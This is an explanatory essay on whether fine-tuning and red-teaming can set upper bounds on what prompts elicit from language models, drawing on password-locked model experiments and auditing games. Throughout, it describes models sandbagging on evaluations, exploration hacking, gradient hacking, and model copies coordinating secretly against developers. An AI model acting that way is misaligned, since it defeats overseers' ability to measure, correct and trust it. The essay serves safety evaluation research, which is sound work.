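# Can fine-tuning and best-effort elicitation bound what any prompt could get from a language model?

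## What would it mean to bound what any prompt can get from a model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes, over very large amounts of data, until its output improves.

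The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, worked examples, pasted documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that means "stop". The model's weights, which were set in training, do not change during this process.

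Without in-context learning, a language model would be a rather fixed machine. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to learn a new task, or get better at an old one, from information in the prompt, with no update to its parameters. Its example is Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from instructional material in the prompt, something a person might need several weeks to learn.

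Developers can also change the weights after the main training run, usually with a small set of data for one task. This is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) someone supplies demonstrations, meaning questions with good answers written out, and the algorithm shifts the weights until the model reproduces answers like them. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score answers. The model produces its own attempts, a test or a judge grades them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (If none of the attempts is any good, RL has nothing to reinforce.)

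A scaffold is software built around a model without changing its weights, such as a tool for running code, a memory file, a loop that allows retries, or a procedure that splits a job into steps. Elicitation is any effort, by prompt, scaffold or fine-tuning, to get the best performance a model is capable of.

### A product without a list of functions

The maker of a general language model can't write down everything it does, as the maker of a pocket calculator can, because what the model does depends partly on the user's prompt. The pseudonymous writer Gwern saw this early, while trying out OpenAI's GPT-3, and called it "prompt programming" in *GPT 3* (2020). The prompt works as a program, so the same unchanged weights write parodies, web-page code or summaries depending on the prompt.

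When a company states that its deployed service cannot help with some dangerous task, the statement, read literally, covers every possible prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of yet and prompts with a hundred pages of documents attached. This is like claiming that a computer will never do something before anyone has chosen its software. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear which functions a given trained model can learn in context, and they want safety assurance to rest on what a system is capable of in general. A test can only show what the system did in the situations the testers set up.

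### What a failed prompt proves

If a model finds a class of software flaw in a test, we know it can find flaws of that class. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. Even a lower bound needs careful interpretation. They point out that a score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but much less about real attacks.

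Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can fail for reasons other than inability. It may have misinterpreted what the tester wanted, safety training may have suppressed the ability without removing it, or the prompt may have been bad. In a July tweet, Gwern (2020) wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and added that most of GPT-3's apparent failures had gone away with another prompt or other settings.

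That is one enthusiast's experience with one model, but *GPT 3* also collects measured results. GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own test on the Word in Context benchmark, but above 70% with better prompting. In French-to-English translation, a tester would reasonably have expected worked examples to help, but a prompt with ten of them did worse than a bare "French:" and "English:" with none, apparently because the examples in that format read like a story to continue.

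Scaffolds can widen the gap further. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in a benchmark's original test. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty. Barnett and Thiergart say newer models may depend less on such help, but they call this prediction very uncertain.

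Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^20 = 10^100 prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is about a sentence. A machine that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. People routinely paste in thousands of tokens, and the number of possible prompts grows with length.

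Random sampling works better than exhaustive search, but it bounds how often prompts succeed rather than what any prompt could get. Suppose testers draw 300 prompts at random from some population and all 300 fail. If 1% of the population worked, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate in that population is below about 1%. This limits what a user who draws prompts from the same population will typically get.

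Showing that fewer than one per cent of prompts work does not limit what the best prompt can get. There are about 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, so up to 10^98 of them could still work, and some may work very well. Even three million straight failures would only push the rate below one in a million, which leaves up to 10^94. People who want something from a model also don't choose prompts at random. They modify whatever nearly worked and share tips with each other, so a prompt that is extremely rare among all strings of tokens can still be found and shared within days.

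### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Saying what a model "can" do requires a definition of ability that doesn't depend on which prompts a tester happens to try. Anwar and colleagues found no agreed definition of "capability" in the field. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers an informal one that works well here. A system *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. If such a prompt exists and the developer doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from the developer, though someone else may know the prompt.

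The word "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the ability themselves. Their example is translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the model then only has to look the words up. Without an exclusion like this, any model that can copy text would count as having every ability whose answers fit in the prompt.

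However, it is unclear whether the exclusion covers Kalamang translation. Instructional material on a language supplies much of the ability to translate it, but the model must still learn from that material, and the definition seems to count such learning as an ability too. Perhaps Gemini 1.5 lacked the ability to translate Kalamang but had the ability to learn it. This distinction may matter very little to the operator of a live service, because a user who uploads the textbook gets the translations. Barnett and Thiergart warn of a more dangerous case, in which a system that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might still acquire the missing skill in context. A developer who relies on the definition of Greenblatt and colleagues must therefore also argue either that users lack the documents that would fill the gap or that the model adds little once they have them.

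The definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. It therefore suits a hosted service, where outsiders can send text but cannot access the weights, and not a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Three claims that go by the name "upper bound"

The most demanding claim is about a mathematical maximum, the highest score that any prompt up to a certain length can achieve. This maximum exists because there are finitely many such prompts, but that does not make it easy to find. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a single text prompt can bring a transformer's average error on a finite list of questions with correct answers down to a permitted level. The transformer (the standard design for language models) has fixed weights, and the prompt can be no longer than some polynomial in the length of the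 longest answer.

They prove this NP-complete, even for a list with only one question. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of them. The result gives Gwern's slogan a formal counterpart. Anyone can prove that a prompt works by running it, but there is no known proof of comparable length, in general, that no such prompt exists, and most computer scientists suspect there never will be. The theorem is about the worst case, though. Its proof builds a special transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, so it doesn't show how hard the question is for an ordinary model and an ordinary task.

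Other theorems concern where the maximum lies, and they support different conclusions. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the prompt as a channel of limited capacity. When a family of tasks carries more information than the channel can transmit, different tasks become indistinguishable to the model, and some error remains whatever the training data or model size. A crude count shows why some limit like this must exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens and 10^105 possible answers of 21 tokens, so those prompts can get a model that always picks the most likely next token to produce at most one in 100,000 of those answers. Yu and colleagues likewise prove that prompts of limited length cannot make a fixed transformer produce every possible set of answers.

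By contrast, Anwar and colleagues report a proof by Petrov and colleagues that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function if given the right prompt, though the construction needs hand-made weights and unrealistically long prompts. None of these results gives a numerical bound for a real model. Knowing that some tasks are beyond the reach of every prompt is little help to a developer who needs to know about a particular task.

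Evaluators therefore cannot establish a mathematical maximum. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant concedes that evaluators cannot give strict guarantees that would survive future elicitation techniques, but says they can make probabilistic forecasts. They would estimate a range for the model's capability and treat the model differently if, say, the 95% upper limit crossed an agreed threshold.

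*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, 2025), a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance in a deployment, and distinguishes two purposes for it. *Human-bounding* elicitation limits what a human adversary could achieve by interacting with the model or modifying it. The developer hires a red team, people who play the attacker, and argues that they are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team has more people and probably more skill, so if it can't get something out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The developer can make this argument by comparing the labour and skill on each side, without knowing what the best possible prompt would get from the model.

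*Generalization-bounding* elicitation addresses a different worry, that inputs in deployment "unlock" dangerous performance that never appeared in testing. Even without an attacker, a model might sandbag (strategically underperform during evaluation) and then show its full ability when it meets certain cues in real work. A skilled red team's failure to find dangerous performance is weak evidence here, because the team may never find the right cue. The developer has to build a stand-in for the model that performs at least as dangerously in testing as the real model would in deployment.

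In Clymer's treatment, both bounds apply to a deployment that does not change. No developer can hire a red team that matches the entire machine learning research community and everything it will publish next year.

Barnett and Thiergart state that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, but they disagree with Clymer mainly about models acting on their own. For misuse by humans, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, and that a team which reliably outperforms the attackers could in principle establish a bound. They object that current evaluations don't meet this standard, and that attackers with leaked weights would be in nearly as good a position as the evaluators. They think the risk from models acting on their own may prove intractable to evaluate, since a misaligned system might use abilities that no evaluator discovered. Clymer regards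 the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question.

More prompting samples only a few more of the 10^100 possible prompts. The argument for fine-tuning is that an algorithm that can change the weights should get at least as much from a model as a person who can change only the text. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on models whose abilities they had hidden behind a password. Anwar and colleagues argue that neither prompting nor fine-tuning can *rigorously* establish that a model lacks a capability. That objection is decisive against a claimed mathematical maximum, but much weaker against a claim about what 100 or even 1,000 contractors could get out of a particular service this year.

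## Why should fine-tuning reach at least as far as the best prompt?

Take a task whose answers a program can mark, such as finding the faulty line in a short piece of code. Write w for the model's weights, p for the text that goes in front of every question, and s(w, p) for the average score, from 0 to 1. Someone who uses a hosted service can choose p but has to accept w. The developer can change both, and one option is to leave w alone. So the best score over all combinations of weights and prompts is at least as high as the best score over prompts with the original weights:

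max over w′ and p of s(w′, p) ≥ max over p of s(w, p)

This is true of any program with two inputs, but it is nearly useless because the developer would still have to search every prompt, as well as every set of weights, to compute the left side.

A more useful version replaces the prompt with a change to the weights. Let p* be the best prompt, which nobody has found. With p* in front of a question, the original model, with weights w, gives each possible answer some probability. Suppose other weights, w′, give each answer that same probability when the model sees only the question. Then s(w′, no prompt) = s(w, p*). If such weights exist for every prompt, the best score over weights with no prompt is at least the best score over prompts, so the developer has to search only the weights.

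Weights are also easier to search than prompts, because a weight can be adjusted slightly and a word can't. Each weight is a number, so a training algorithm called gradient descent can calculate whether raising it slightly would make the right answers more likely, and can do this for billions of weights at once.

Fine-tuned weights could plausibly match the effect of a short instruction, which mostly changes how the model approaches the question. It is less clear that they could replace a hundred pages of documents. The model computes something for every token of those pages, and later tokens can draw on all of it, so the new weights would have to produce the same effect with far fewer tokens to compute over. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the documents in the prompt and fine-tuning the model to use them, but only if the developer knows which documents users will bring.

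### Context distillation

For a prompt that someone already has, there is a procedure that looks for the matching weights. Askell and colleagues (2021) described it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* under the name context distillation, and Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) developed it further in *Learning by Distilling Context*. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher keeps the original weights and sees the prompt followed by a question. The student sees the question alone, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

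L(w′) = average over questions x of KL( P_w(answer | p, x) ‖ P_w′(answer | x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Askell and colleagues used a long prompt to make a model act as a helpful assistant, and wanted the same behaviour without the prompt. Snell and colleagues also let the teacher write out its working and trained the student to give the final answer directly.

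A small L limits how much the student can lose. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the average scores of teacher and student differ by at most the square root of L/2. If training brings L down to 0.02, the student scores within √0.01 = 0.1 of the teacher, or ten percentage points, on questions from the same source. (This is the worst case, and the real difference is usually smaller.)

Context distillation can therefore confirm, one prompt at a time, that a change in weights can reproduce a prompt's effect. It cannot bound what an undiscovered prompt could elicit, because the teacher is the model run with that prompt. An evaluator worried about p* has to train on demonstrations or an RL reward instead, and neither is guaranteed to produce weights that match p*.

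### Good weights can exist without training finding them

The best score over all possible weights is also much too high to be informative. If the test has a fixed list of questions with short answers, some weights store the answers, so the maximum reflects the size of the network more than this model's abilities. Evaluators start from w, train for a while, and measure the score of the resulting weights, rather than computing that maximum. The score they measure can be higher or lower than s(w, p*), and it can be lower for four reasons.

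The training data may be worse than what the model could produce. A model trained with SFT on human demonstrations learns to work like the people who wrote them. Clymer's post for Redwood Research gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that learned to imitate the experts would check its score less often and might do worse. Demonstrators can partly compensate by taking more time, since they can spend a week on an action that an agent generates in five minutes.

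The optimisation may fail because the developer chooses bad settings, stops too early, or has too few demonstrations. Clymer also describes an ability that training may not reach. Suppose a future model can learn on the job over a month by updating an internal memory, having acquired this skill by generalising from training on tasks that lasted days. Training algorithms for such architectures have trouble with very long sequences, so the developer might be unable to train for a skill that the model shows in use.

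Improvement on the training tasks may not carry over to the test. Clymer imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If collusion between models lands in the test set and the model underperforms only on collusion, training never corrects the underperformance. A random split guarantees that the two sets are similar only if there are many tasks. When answers are long, training and test also differ because the model continues text written by a person during SFT but continues its own text during the test.

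Finally, regardless of how the model was trained, the evaluators may test it with fewer tools or a smaller inference budget than users have. The inequality compares weights and prompts under the same conditions, so it doesn't apply when the fine-tuned model must answer at once and the original model can run code and try a hundred times.

An invented example shows how the four losses add up. Suppose the best weights that ideal training could reach from w would score 95% on the code task, and the unknown best prompt would score 80% with the tools that users have. The developer's best prompt scores 55%. Team A has 3,000 expert demonstrations, tries several training settings, tests on questions from the same pool, and gives the model the users' tools. Team B has 200 demonstrations by hurried contractors, does one run with default settings, trains on Python but tests on C, and makes the model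 answer without running anything.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Best reachable weights | 95 | 95 |
| Loss from the data | −4 | −10 |
| Loss from optimisation | −3 | −4 |
| Loss in carrying over to the test | −2 | −5 |
| Loss from missing tools and budget | 0 | −7 |
| Measured score | 86 | 69 |
| Best prompt | 80 | 80 |
| Does the bound hold? | yes | no |

The bound holds whenever the losses add up to no more than the headroom, which is the distance between the best reachable weights and the best prompt, here 15 points. Neither team can see the headroom. Team B sees its score rise from 55 to 69, which looks like successful elicitation, but beating its own best prompt is no evidence that it has beaten everyone else's. If the developer's danger line were at 75, it would release a model that the best prompt could take five points over the line.

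### How much can a prompt do that weights can't?

The size of the headroom depends partly on how powerful prompts are compared with changes to the model's weights. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies this for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The head computes q from the current token and k_j from each token j, and gives token j a raw weight of exp(q·k_j). It then divides each raw weight by their total so that the shares add up to 100%.

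A prompt adds more raw weights to the total, which shrinks the share of every token in the question. It doesn't change the ratio between any two of them, since exp(q·k_1)/exp(q·k_2) doesn't involve the prompt. If three tokens of a question had 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention and a prompt takes half, they end up with 30%, 15% and 5%. The head's output becomes

(1 − α) × (old output) + α × (a mix of information from the prompt),

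where α is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Fine-tuning can change how the head computes q and k, so it can rearrange the shares.

Petrov and colleagues also tested prefix-tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains a set of vectors to go in front of the input. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so a prefix can do more than a text prompt of the same length. The researchers took a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order and tried to get it to sort them in descending order. Prefix-tuning failed, although fine-tuning all the weights worked. When the transformer had already learned several tasks, a prefix could select the one the researchers wanted.

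This supports the argument for fine-tuning, but the exact result is for a single layer. In a deeper network, the prompt changes the first layer's output, so later layers compute different q and k, and the shares can change. There may be no such limit for a model with hand-made weights and an extremely long prompt, according to a proof about continuous functions that Anwar and colleagues report.

*Learning without training* by Dherin and colleagues (2025) approaches the same question from the other side, by showing that a prompt acts like a change to the weights. Consider one transformer block, an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output at the last token when the model sees the question alone, and a′ the output when it sees the prompt as well. Then

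W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying out the right side confirms this. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the second term is W(a′ − a), and adding W a gives W a′. So removing the prompt and adding ΔW to the weights gives the feed-forward network exactly the same values to process as the prompt did.

ΔW contains a, which depends on the question, so the identity gives a different weight change for every question, but a fine-tuned model has to use one change for all of them. In a single block where a has 4,096 entries, one new matrix can match the prompt's effect exactly on up to 4,096 questions, provided their vectors a are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). With more questions, one matrix can in general only approximate the effect. A real model has dozens of blocks and more matrices to adjust, so 4,096 is not an estimate of how many questions fine-tuning can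 match. The identity makes it plausible that weights can imitate a prompt, but it doesn't prove that one set of weights can do so for every question, or that training on demonstrations would find those weights.

### What if the model resists?

The argument so far assumes that the model doesn't try to influence the result. Much of the interest in fine-tuning comes from the worry that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) ranks capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, by what we have to assume about a model that sandbags.

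Testing without any fine-tuning needs the largest assumption, that the model isn't gaming the evaluation. Such a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that recognises it is free to give any answer. Hubinger doubts that more realistic tests can solve this, because a cautious model could assume it is always being tested until it sees something a tester couldn't fake. His example, borrowed from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that no one is known to have factored. A model could check the factors with one multiplication, but testers who don't know them can't put them in a test.

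RL on the task itself requires a weaker assumption, that the model is not *exploration hacking*, or avoiding successful actions so that training never rewards them. Hubinger's example is a model that can rent cloud servers and train other models on them, but never does so during RL. Adding some human demonstrations would fix the problem, but people mostly choose RL for tasks that they can grade but can't demonstrate. Hubinger suggests starting with SFT on weak demonstrations and then using RL to look for stronger performance. A model that can't tell which tasks humans can demonstrate wouldn't know when holding back is safe. Clymer adds that overseers can propose a strategy and check whether the model follows it.

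Hubinger ranks SFT on examples that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with the test questions as the most trustworthy kind of fine-tuning. For example, a developer might collect a large set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The developer supplies the answers, so the model doesn't have to explore to find them and can't sabotage training by exploring badly. The remaining risk is *gradient hacking*, in which a model arranges its own computation so that gradient descent fails to change it in the intended way. In one speculative form, a model commits to failing badly whenever its goal has changed, so that any small step away from the goal makes the training loss worse. Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be so difficult that evaluators can trust i.i.d. fine-tuning until models are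 well beyond human ability, except where a model can edit its own weights or keep a record of its commitments.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* discusses research on tamper resistance, which gives indirect evidence that a model would struggle to resist fine-tuning. In this research, engineers try to make a model's safety properties survive later fine-tuning. One method, TAR, optimises the weights for this by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it. A gradient-hacking model, which tries to resist fine-tuning from the inside, would have to find similarly resistant weights while controlling only its own outputs and internal representations. If engineers with full control of the data and the optimiser can't do this, a model of roughly human intelligence probably can't either.

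However, even with i.i.d. examples, an ordinary bad training run can leave a fully cooperative model performing worse than it would with its best prompt. Clymer cites Hubinger's emphasis on gradient hacking but says he is more worried about "boring failures", the poor demonstrations, small samples and failed optimisation that left Team B without a bound.

### How much training should it take?

Clymer argues that when SFT works, it should work quickly. If a model holds back because of a line of reasoning like "this is a test, so I should do badly", gradient descent can lower the loss just by removing that reasoning. "Don't sandbag" is a simple rule, like "don't refuse", and removing refusals takes very few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover abilities they had hidden on purpose.

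Clymer then generalises this to any case where the model does well in deployment and badly in a similar test. If the two situations are similar, little information separates them, so the weights would need to change only enough to suppress the features that mark the test and to produce the internal state that deployment cues would have produced. He says "Who knows" whether gradient descent would really do this, but a small change could be enough.

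Choosing one of the 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens takes about 332 bits. Suppose one of these prompts makes the model answer every question correctly, and someone with unlimited computing power looks for any prompt that gets n random training questions right. A prompt that is wrong more than 10% of the time passes this test with probability below 0.9^n. With n = 2,300 that is about 10^−105, so the chance that any such prompt passes is less than one in 100,000. A few thousand examples therefore contain enough information to pick out a short prompt that is at least 90% accurate. The difficulty is the search, which Yu and colleagues proved to be NP-complete. Fine-tuning instead searches over weights, which usually works well but lacks this guarantee.

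These arguments need someone who can demonstrate the task. A bolder hypothesis among alignment researchers is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model that isn't wildly superhuman to do any task it is capable of, as long as people can verify that it has done the task. If this is true, testers could usually train a capable model to break into a computer even if they had no idea how to do it themselves. Models could also seldom sandbag successfully on tasks that people can verify.

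Exploration hacking is the obvious way for the hypothesis to fail. For example, copies of a model might share a secret password for coordinating against their developers. Testers could check a guess by giving it to another copy and watching how that copy behaves, but if the model assigns almost no probability to the right string, RL will in practice never sample it.

Another objection is that the hypothesis may be circular. Researchers often say that a model "can" do a task if a little fine-tuning gets it to do so, which makes the hypothesis true by definition. One proposed fix counts a model as capable if fine-tuning on at most about 1,000 demonstrations *would* make it do the task. These demonstrations can be hypothetical, the ones a competent team that knew how to do the task would write without tailoring them to the model. The hypothesis then becomes a substantive claim that developers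 who can check the task but not do it could get the same performance with a large budget, perhaps 1% of the cost of pre-training. For models that might be able to gradient hack, the proposal instead counts a model as capable if it would do the task when doing so served its own goals.

This definition differs from that of Greenblatt and colleagues, who count an ability if a reasonable prompt would bring it out. With 1,000 demonstrations, a model might learn a skill that no prompt could bring out. Counting that skill would overestimate what prompts can do, which is safe for an upper bound. The bound would fail if some prompt brought out a skill that 1,000 demonstrations didn't, and nothing in this definition rules that out.

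### A strong claim and a weak claim

People who call fine-tuning an upper bound may mean that no prompt will beat the score from a single fine-tuning run. Team B is a counterexample, so this strong claim can't be true in general. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (Chapman, 2024) argues against it on the grounds that a fine-tuned score in one prompt format doesn't usefully bound performance when the same information comes in another format. Fine-tuning results also vary with the learning rate, the number of steps and even the random seed, so one run is a sample from the scores that fine-tuning could give.

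The weak claim is that hard work on fine-tuning gets more out of a model than the same amount of work on prompts. The talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* illustrates this with GPT-3. Users put worked examples in the prompt and told the model that it was an expert, with mixed results. Training the model to follow instructions worked much better. This example does little more than make the weak claim plausible, because it is a recollection about one early model and instruction training is broader than fine-tuning on a single task.

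The weak claim can still produce a bound if one adds an estimate of other people's effort. Write F(e) for the score that a developer reaches by spending effort e on fine-tuning, and P(e) for the score that the same effort on prompts would reach. The weak claim is that F(e) ≥ P(e). More effort on prompts never lowers the best result so far, so if outsiders spend e′, which is no more than e, then

P(e′) ≤ P(e) ≤ F(e).

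The developer's fine-tuned score then bounds what those outsiders will get. The strong claim would need F from a single fine-tuning run to exceed P from unlimited prompting effort. The weak claim needs only that the developer worked at least as hard as the outsiders, the comparison of labour and skill that Clymer asks for in human-bounding elicitation.

Effort isn't a single quantity. A developer may have more computing power while outsiders have more time, more people and better knowledge of the subject, and e′ keeps growing while the model is in use. The cost also grows with the number of abilities. If a thorough attempt at one ability costs 1% of the pre-training budget, attempts at a hundred separate abilities cost as much as pre-training. A developer who can't afford that has to hope that training a model to perform as well as it can on a few tasks makes it do so on the others too.

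## Does fine-tuning recover abilities that ordinary prompts miss?

Nobody knows the best possible prompt for an ordinary model, so nobody can check whether fine-tuning has matched it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password is then the target for attempts to recover the ability without it.

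The password stands in for the unknown best prompt. It counts as a reasonable prompt because it tells the model nothing about how to do the task, and a tester who doesn't know it is very unlikely to guess it. Experimenters can then measure how much of the hidden performance comes back:

recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after training, then training has recovered 30 of the 40 percentage points between the locked and password scores, or 75%. That might be enough for someone who wants to use the ability, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound needs a recovery of at least 100%, or must add a margin to the measured score.

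### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these password-locked models in 2024. They fine-tuned a capable model on good answers to problems that included the password and on a much weaker model's answers to problems that didn't, so without the password the locked model performed about as badly as the weak one. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so the model had to learn the actual sentence rather than react to any odd remark.

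They did this for four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques (explaining a bug) | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's critiques |
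| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | correct answers |

Pythia-1B has about one billion weights, and the models with "7B" in their names have about seven billion. The researchers used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing. Each MMLU prompt contained a worked example with the correct answer. This taught the locked model to answer badly even after seeing a good example, which made it harder to unlock with the most obvious kind of prompt.

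### How many demonstrations does it take?

For tasks with long answers, training several hundred times on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On code and MATH, the score came close to the ceiling, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fine-tuning needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits, so a model can fit a handful of answers by memorising them or by learning an irrelevant rule such as "choose B more often". It is much harder to fit a page of working code in these ways.

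They used test scores to choose the number of passes through the training data, which makes fine-tuning look slightly better than it is. This matters little for an upper bound, because an evaluator with the correct answers can do the same, and any error it causes makes the estimate too high.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times as large. In an exercise run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find the underperformers, but its prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden performance. The organisers later let the second team train the models. For each test, it chose one transcript in which Claude Opus 4 solved a problem that the model had struggled with, trained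 on that transcript for many passes, and kept the version that scored best.

After this training, the locked model Cedar always scored higher than with its password. Another locked model, Oak, underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles. The team ran out of time to train on those puzzles, but a later analysis found that one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. This is a recovery of about 270% by the formula above.

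A recovery that high is no problem for an upper bound, although it makes the bound loose. Taylor and colleagues also saw gains in models that weren't hiding anything, including ten points for one of them on a set of difficult science questions. (Tic-tac-toe scores went up to nearly 100% in most cases, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstration.)

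### Demonstrations that are worse than the model

Code critiques were the exception in the experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues. After training on GPT-4's critiques, the locked model still scored well below its score with the password. The researchers had built the hidden ability with RL, which produced better critiques than SFT on GPT-4's critiques could. When they trained the locked model on samples of the hidden critiques themselves, it came very close to its score with the password. So the model could have learned from better demonstrations, but an evaluator without the password wouldn't have those samples.

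Greenblatt and colleagues made the same point more directly by fine-tuning the locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, probably because its mistakes were hard to imitate fully, but they were often far below the ceiling. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

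*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* considers future models that reason in idiosyncratic English, or in internal numbers instead of words. Demonstrations for such models may also become harder to supply, because a person or another model can write a correct answer for them to imitate, but not the reasoning they would have used to reach it.

### Does unlocking one task unlock the others?

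An evaluator who can't train on every dangerous task needs fine-tuning on some tasks to recover abilities on others. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training on 512 demonstrations from one domain and testing on the rest. They divided the MATH problems into algebra, geometry and numbers, or by difficulty, and training on any one group completely unlocked the others. Results on MMLU varied more, but training on one group of subjects usually recovered about as much as training on all of them. The effect also spread between code and MATH in a model they had locked on both.

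The researchers expected separate passwords to stop training on one domain from unlocking the others. If biology and law questions have different passwords, a model could in principle learn to answer biology properly and stay bad at law. But training on one domain still unlocked the others about as well. The researchers suggest that "give the right answer" is a more prominent concept in the model than "give the right answer in biology". The separate locks were also of lower quality, though, which may have made them easier to open.

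Training a model on one test may not raise its score on another if it underperforms only on the second. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on one of them usually raised its scores on the others. Oak underperformed only on the hacking puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems, its score on those problems rose by seven points, but its score on the hacking puzzles didn't rise.

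This resembles the case Clymer imagined, in which a model underperforms only on a task missing from the training set. Oak was not underperforming on the reasoning problems, so there was no reason to expect training on them to remove whatever made it fail elsewhere. In their main experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model only on domains where it underperformed. They also tried training on a domain they had left out of the locking, but the lock had spread to it, so the model underperformed there too. Their results therefore support extrapolating from one task to another only if the model underperforms on both, and an evaluator doesn't know whether it does.

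### Rewards without good demonstrations

Sometimes people can tell a good answer from a bad one but can't produce a good one. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of RL. In one, expert iteration, the locked model attempts 640 problems, a program marks the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the best 64. They repeat this with the improved model for 50 rounds.

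The model's starting accuracy strongly affects how many correct answers it trains on. If the model is right 10% of the time, a round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training batch. If it is right 1% of the time, a round produces about six, so the batch is about 10% correct, ten times the model's own rate. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, a round has a 94% chance of producing no correct answers, in which case the model trains on 64 wrong ones.

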